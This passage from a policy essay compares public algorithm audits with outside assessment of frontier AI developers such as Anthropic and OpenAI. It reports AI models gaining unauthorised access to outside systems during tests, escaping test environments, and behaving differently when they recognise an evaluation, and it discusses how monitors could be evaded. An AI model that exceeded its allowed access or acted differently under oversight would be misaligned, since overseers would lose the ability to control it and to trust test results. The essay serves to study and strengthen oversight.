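Reviewers may also step in at the wrong times. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on college admissions, cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Explanations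 have a mixed record in medicine too, and can increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

People do not always defer to an algorithm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an older study by Stevenson, in which judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. An agency in that position has bought a model that changes little. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine describe British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistakes.

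Medical records drafted by software seem to be much more accurate when doctors check them. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts these records from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing, and would be strongly tempted to skim.

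*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a small study of an AI system that drafts discharge notes, found one invented detail in 50 drafts, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. Six drafts left out information, but the physicians left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes they wrote by hand on the same cases. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing details were not critical to safety. The comparison also shows why an approver should test people and software on the same cases, since the software's omissions look worse when nobody has counted how often doctors make them.

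A note is probably easier to check than a prediction. Doctors who treated a patient know whether they applied a splint, but a probation officer cannot look up whether someone will reoffend. The evidence therefore supports Ontario's reliance on review more than the Dutch probation service's, although that support is weaker for catching details a note leaves out.

The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that simply including a human reviewer is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, often because the organisation set up the review badly or the reviewer lacks control over the system. An approver can check whether human review works by testing the reviewers as well as the software. For example, a buyer could give doctors simulated consultations and draft notes containing 50 planted errors, then count how many they correct. The researchers writing in The Parliament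 Magazine want the EU's AI Act to require tests of human oversight.

### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

Auditors choose subjects where they expect problems, so their findings cannot show how often approval fails. The Algemene Rekenkamer acknowledged this limit in its audit of nine Dutch algorithms. Ontario's audit office considers earlier audit results and the money at risk when it chooses what to audit, according to the recruitment firm Boyden's *Executive Brief* on the office.

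Audits rarely cover the systems that approval stopped, so their findings can look the same whether approval works well or not at all. Suppose agencies in one country propose 1,000 systems, 100 of them faulty, and approval stops 80 of the faulty ones and none of the others. Of the 920 systems in use, 20 are faulty, or about 2%. Auditors pick the ten that worry them most and find that six are faulty. In another country, agencies propose the same 1,000 systems and approval stops nothing, so 100 of the systems in use are faulty. Auditors who pick ten in the same way there could also find six.

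The auditors published the errors of the 20 AI scribes that Supply Ontario approved, but not those of any it rejected. If the rejected scribes made many more errors, the scoring did some good despite its flaws.

Many systems have never been audited, which creates a bias in the other direction. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) notes that only a few Dutch local audit institutions examine AI, and they do so sporadically. After Rotterdam's auditors criticised the city's welfare model, a member of parliament asked about algorithms in other local governments. The responsible minister decided against a national investigation, partly because such investigations were up to the municipalities, according to the Dutch magazine Compact. Auditors can also miss faults in the systems they do examine.

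The cases prove that each of these failures can happen. To learn how common the failures are, an audit office would have to choose systems at random from a complete list, which few governments have.

### How often agencies act on the findings

Audit offices publish figures on how many of their recommendations agencies carry out. The figures below cover audits on many subjects, with no separate breakdown for AI.

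The Auditor General of Ontario (2025) reported that, two years after its 2023 audits, organisations had fully carried out 31% of the recommended actions and were working on another 40%. Five years after its 2020 audits, they had fully carried out 70%. The two figures cover different recommendations, but they suggest that many changes take longer than two years. If the province's AI audit follows the same pattern, about a third of its recommended actions will be complete by the 2028 follow-up.

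The most relevant of the 2023 audits may be one on the security and operation of the government's IT systems. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Summary of Follow-Up Reports on 2023 Annual Report Performance Audits* (2025), the equivalent of 12 of that audit's 30 recommended actions were complete. Follow-ups are less thorough than audits, according to the same summary. The office mainly talks to the audited bodies, analyses their status reports and reviews selected documents, so it cannot give a high level of assurance that the changes work.

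Rates elsewhere vary widely:

- In British Columbia, government organisations had carried out 66% of 151 recommendations from audits published between 2019 and 2023, according to the Office of the Auditor General of B.C.'s *Government implemented two-thirds of recommendations to improve programs and services* (2025).
- In Manitoba, they had carried out or otherwise resolved 39% of 297 recommendations after four years, according to the Auditor General of Manitoba's *Follow-up of Previously Issued Recommendations*.
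- US federal bodies have carried out about 84% of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations that GAO has made since 2010.
- In Colorado, the state audit office, OSA, counted 94% of the recommendations from five years of audits that agencies had agreed to.

Colorado's figure leaves out the 2% of recommendations that agencies rejected, but including them would lower the rate only to 92%. A likelier reason for the high figure is that it includes financial audits, whose recommendations may be easier to carry out than those of performance audits.

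Some of these figures also rely on self-reporting. Manitoba's latest figure, 44% of 57 recommendations, counts those "reported as implemented". Toronto's managers also assess their own progress, but the city's Auditor General verifies their assessments before reporting the results to the audit committee.

An agency can act on most of an auditor's recommendations without fixing the underlying fault. Australia's Ombudsman reported significant progress on his office's Robodebt recommendations while the department was still averaging incomes, because the recommendations did not include ending that practice. Agencies can also leave a fault unfixed after auditors identify it. Two of the Algemene Rekenkamer's four recommendations in 2022, on contracts with suppliers and on IT controls, repeated its advice from the year before.

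## What this suggests for outside oversight of frontier AI

The audited systems mostly did one job for one public body. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, comes from a few private companies that public audit offices have no general right to inspect. Outside organisations that examine a developer's models or safety practices, called third-party assessors, get access mainly by agreement with the company. In autumn 2026, two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to let such assessors work on their premises.

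### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, beginning with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September 2026 promise by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

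Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work on these terms. Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact some sensitive information.

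METR judges Anthropic's evidence separately from its conclusions, as a good auditor would. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. That evidence included a small internal survey about how people used the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

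Anthropic's next report came out in August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the report's section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, and they read only the company's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

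METR saw much more for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reader of the public statement could have imagined a factor of 1.2, at which a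 year's research takes ten months, whereas at 1.97 it takes about six.

Readers cannot check most of METR's own reasoning, however. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company did not want other developers to get information that could speed up their work. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

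### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations, each with a narrower task:

- Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months.
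- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It may set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

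In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's task looks a lot like contract work. Of the four tasks, it is the least like an audit, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main readers of the results.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will also test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential information. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

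Apollo faces a different limit. It can report what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it could keep an unwelcome fact out of a report when the only evidence is an engineer's statement.

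Critics told NPR that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Transluce itself writes that its access is not "employee-like".

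*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company skipped one of its own safety checks, because readers may need to know that before the company fixes the problem.

### What the law allows, and what Congress is considering

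Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models without the providers' permission, and restrict their sale. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

But the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the scope of that exemption may soon matter. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

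Three main proposals on frontier AI are before the US Congress, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a regulator but no binding federal safety standards. Anthropic has drafted its own variation on the FRONTIER Act, and the draft leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and objects that it would have overridden a great deal of state law.

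Schiff's bill and the SAFE AI Act differ in much the same way as the pre-audit and post-audit that INTOSAI compared in 1977. Evaluators inside a company can see problems during training, months before there is anything to approve. If Congress adopted both ideas, it could give the two jobs to separate offices so that no office audits its own approvals.

### How these powers compare with a public auditor's

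| | Public audit office | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A legal right | Employee-like, by agreement | Selected models, records and staff, by agreement | A legal right |
| Choice of scope | The office decides | A broad role that Anthropic's pledge describes | Agreed with OpenAI | The Commission decides, within the AI Act |
| Payment | Public money | Workspace and equipment from Anthropic | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers its computing costs | Public money |
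| Publication | The office reports to the legislature | No veto, some redactions | Redactions, and for Transluce no results on internal-only models | The Commission must protect trade secrets |
| Reply | Audited bodies normally have to comment | No legal duty | No legal duty | Providers must supply the information it requests |
| Follow-up | Routine in many offices | Repeated reviews, by agreement | Transluce plans a fuller assessment in 2027 | Orders and fines |

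Ontario's Auditor General may already station staff inside a ministry, and the minister cannot remove them. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, can end their arrangements with assessors, so an assessor who expects to need access again has a reason to be tactful.

The assessors do have some advantages. An audit office usually has to learn a system from the people who run it, while METR's staff test frontier models as their main work. The Transluce pilot was unpaid, so it raises less concern about financial influence than New York City's bias audits, for which the client pays the auditor. But METR has relied on help from companies, and acknowledges that several developers have provided it with access and tokens, the units in which companies measure use of their models.

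### Audit practices worth copying

Public auditors found some of the clearest faults by asking for the record behind a statement. Checking records has already worked at Anthropic. In July 2026, the company disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online.

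Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff, while later compiling transcripts to share with METR, found a set that the first search had missed and that contained a fourth incident. The need to hand over the files led staff to this incident before METR had found anything.

Oversight of frontier AI could also use minimum thresholds, which Ontario's purchase of AI note-takers lacked. A developer could fix in advance which test results would stop a release, whatever the model's other merits. Anthropic has thresholds but controls them itself. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists two that it had updated since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but the threshold offers no protection if the company can change it just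 before a model crosses it. An assessor could publish the old and new versions side by side and judge the model against both.

Assessors should also check a model again after its release. AI developers change safeguards and monitoring while people are using a model, so faults can appear after testing, as they did in the Dutch reoffending score. A later assessment can also turn out in the company's favour, as METR's review of the February report did.

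Audit offices print the audited body's reply, which can inform readers, as Supply Ontario's refusal to give accuracy more weight did. In May, METR similarly published its original review together with an updated one that covered the corrections it expected from Anthropic, and advised readers to start with the original. Readers can therefore see what was wrong and what Anthropic planned to change. If a company quietly corrects its report before the assessor publishes, it gets a better verdict, and readers never learn how reliable the first version was.

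### Where frontier AI is different

The Dutch auditors could build their framework from laws and established security standards, but there is much less to build on for frontier AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An assessor can still check narrower claims, such as that a company monitors all its internal AI agents, but a company could pass every such check and still have a dangerous model.

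The worst harms are also too rare to count. An auditor can estimate how many benefit debts are wrong from a few hundred cases. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious. Suppose there really were only four, and auditors had instead read a random 53% of the transcripts. The chance of missing all four would have been:

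(1 − 0.53)⁴ ≈ 5%

Assessors reading transcripts at random would have had to read about 250 million to be 95% sure of finding even one incident. They therefore have to search where trouble is likely, and their findings depend on how good that search is. They could test the company's scan by planting invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds. METR has already tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems by trying to get past them.

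Assessors may have no past catastrophe to learn from, so they have to reason from near misses and from what a model can do. Reasonable people will weigh this evidence differently.

Models may also behave differently in a test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". A Dutch customs rule gives the same result whether or not an auditor is watching, but Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. Anthropic's August report lists, as one limit of its assessment, the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

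Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, assessors will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of all tests. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they would need about 3,000 tests, compared with about 300 if the model recognised none. If it recognises every test, testing will never reveal the misbehaviour. Records of real work help somewhat, and Apollo plans to check whether OpenAI's models have worked against their developers during internal use.

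Much of the risk also arises before anyone outside the company can use the model. A benefits algorithm cannot harm claimants until an agency starts using it, so a check just before launch is early enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for frontier AI, because a model could do damage during internal use or tamper with the training of its successor. In summer 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo points out that the problem arose much earlier in development, whereas outside testers usually saw the final version of a model. Approval before release, as in Schiff's bill, would not have prevented the attack, although evaluators inside the company might have.

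Outside audits also lag behind the systems they assess. Ontario's auditors reported in May 2026 on software that the province had tested for a 2024 purchase. METR works faster. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed a single month and was published about two months later. But METR's November verdict on Anthropic's automated research concerned the models of 15 July, almost four months earlier. Findings about a company's practices stay useful longer than findings about a model. For example, if the company's search of its own records misses things, it will miss them for the next model too.

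### Proposals for auditing AI developers

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make the makers and users of algorithms accountable, and that much depended on how the institutions around the audits were designed. New York City's audit law has since supported this conclusion, because employers could decide whether it applied to them.

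*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes outside audits of the leading AI developers. Auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

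Such levels would make the present arrangements easier to compare. A six-week pilot does not justify the same confidence as a permanent team with staff passes, though newspapers might describe both in the same words. Public auditors make a similar distinction between limited and reasonable assurance. But the levels would not settle what counts as safe enough, which is the harder problem for an auditor without agreed criteria.

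Cotra therefore doubts that verification should come first. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, much as scientists would, and to publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then try the same methods, and outside scientists could judge the investigators' reasoning. Her proposal suits open scientific questions, such as whether a training method only teaches a model to pass safety tests. Ordinary verification already works for a claim like "we searched all our transcripts", as the fourth incident at Anthropic suggests.

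A more modest step is to agree on working conditions for assessors. Transluce will describe the terms of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If every assessor did the same, readers could quickly see which ones had been allowed to speak to staff.

### Secrecy, cost, capture and false assurance

Developers object that they cannot publish everything their assessors see, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. This is true of many details, but if a public report omits its main evidence, readers have to trust the assessor instead of the company. METR's right to state which conclusions depend on redacted material partly addresses this problem. Giving the full version to someone who does not work for the company's management would also help. OpenAI's board committee is closer to this than its executives are, but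 it is still part of the organisation. A government office with a duty of confidentiality would be more independent. Even then, access to confidential material does not guarantee an independent assessment. Britain's Independent Monitoring Authority had such access and still relied partly, at second hand, on the benefits department's own account.

Auditing a frontier AI developer could cost more than the A$893,000 Australia spent auditing its tax office, because that audit did not fully test the models and work at a developer needs rarer skills. But only a few companies develop frontier models, so a few good teams could cover them, which makes cost a smaller problem than it may seem. Finding the people may be harder than finding the money. Gyges considers METR too small to check Anthropic, and METR has since also taken on work at OpenAI. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said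 that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. If a test is repeatable, a second team can check the first team's work without starting from scratch.

Capture, in which overseers come to share the interests of those they oversee, is a more serious worry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

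METR's record is the best evidence that assessors who depend on a company for access can still criticize it. METR has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed, which a captured assessor would be unlikely to write. But those findings did not force Anthropic to stop anything, and the pressure on assessors will be greater when a finding might delay a valuable product. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, and OpenAI has rules on conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods, but neither measure protects an assessor from losing access. Congress could give evaluators inside AI companies the kind of security that Ontario's law gives its Auditor General.

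Public audit gives the most support to the objection that a weak review can be worse than none. Robodebt's supporters could use the Ombudsman's report to deflect criticism, and an AI company could likewise quote METR's agreement that risk is low and leave out its criticism of the evidence. Assessors can make this harder by putting the agreement and the criticism in the same sentence, and by listing what they could not examine, as Apollo has promised to do. They can also decline to give an opinion, as public auditors sometimes do.
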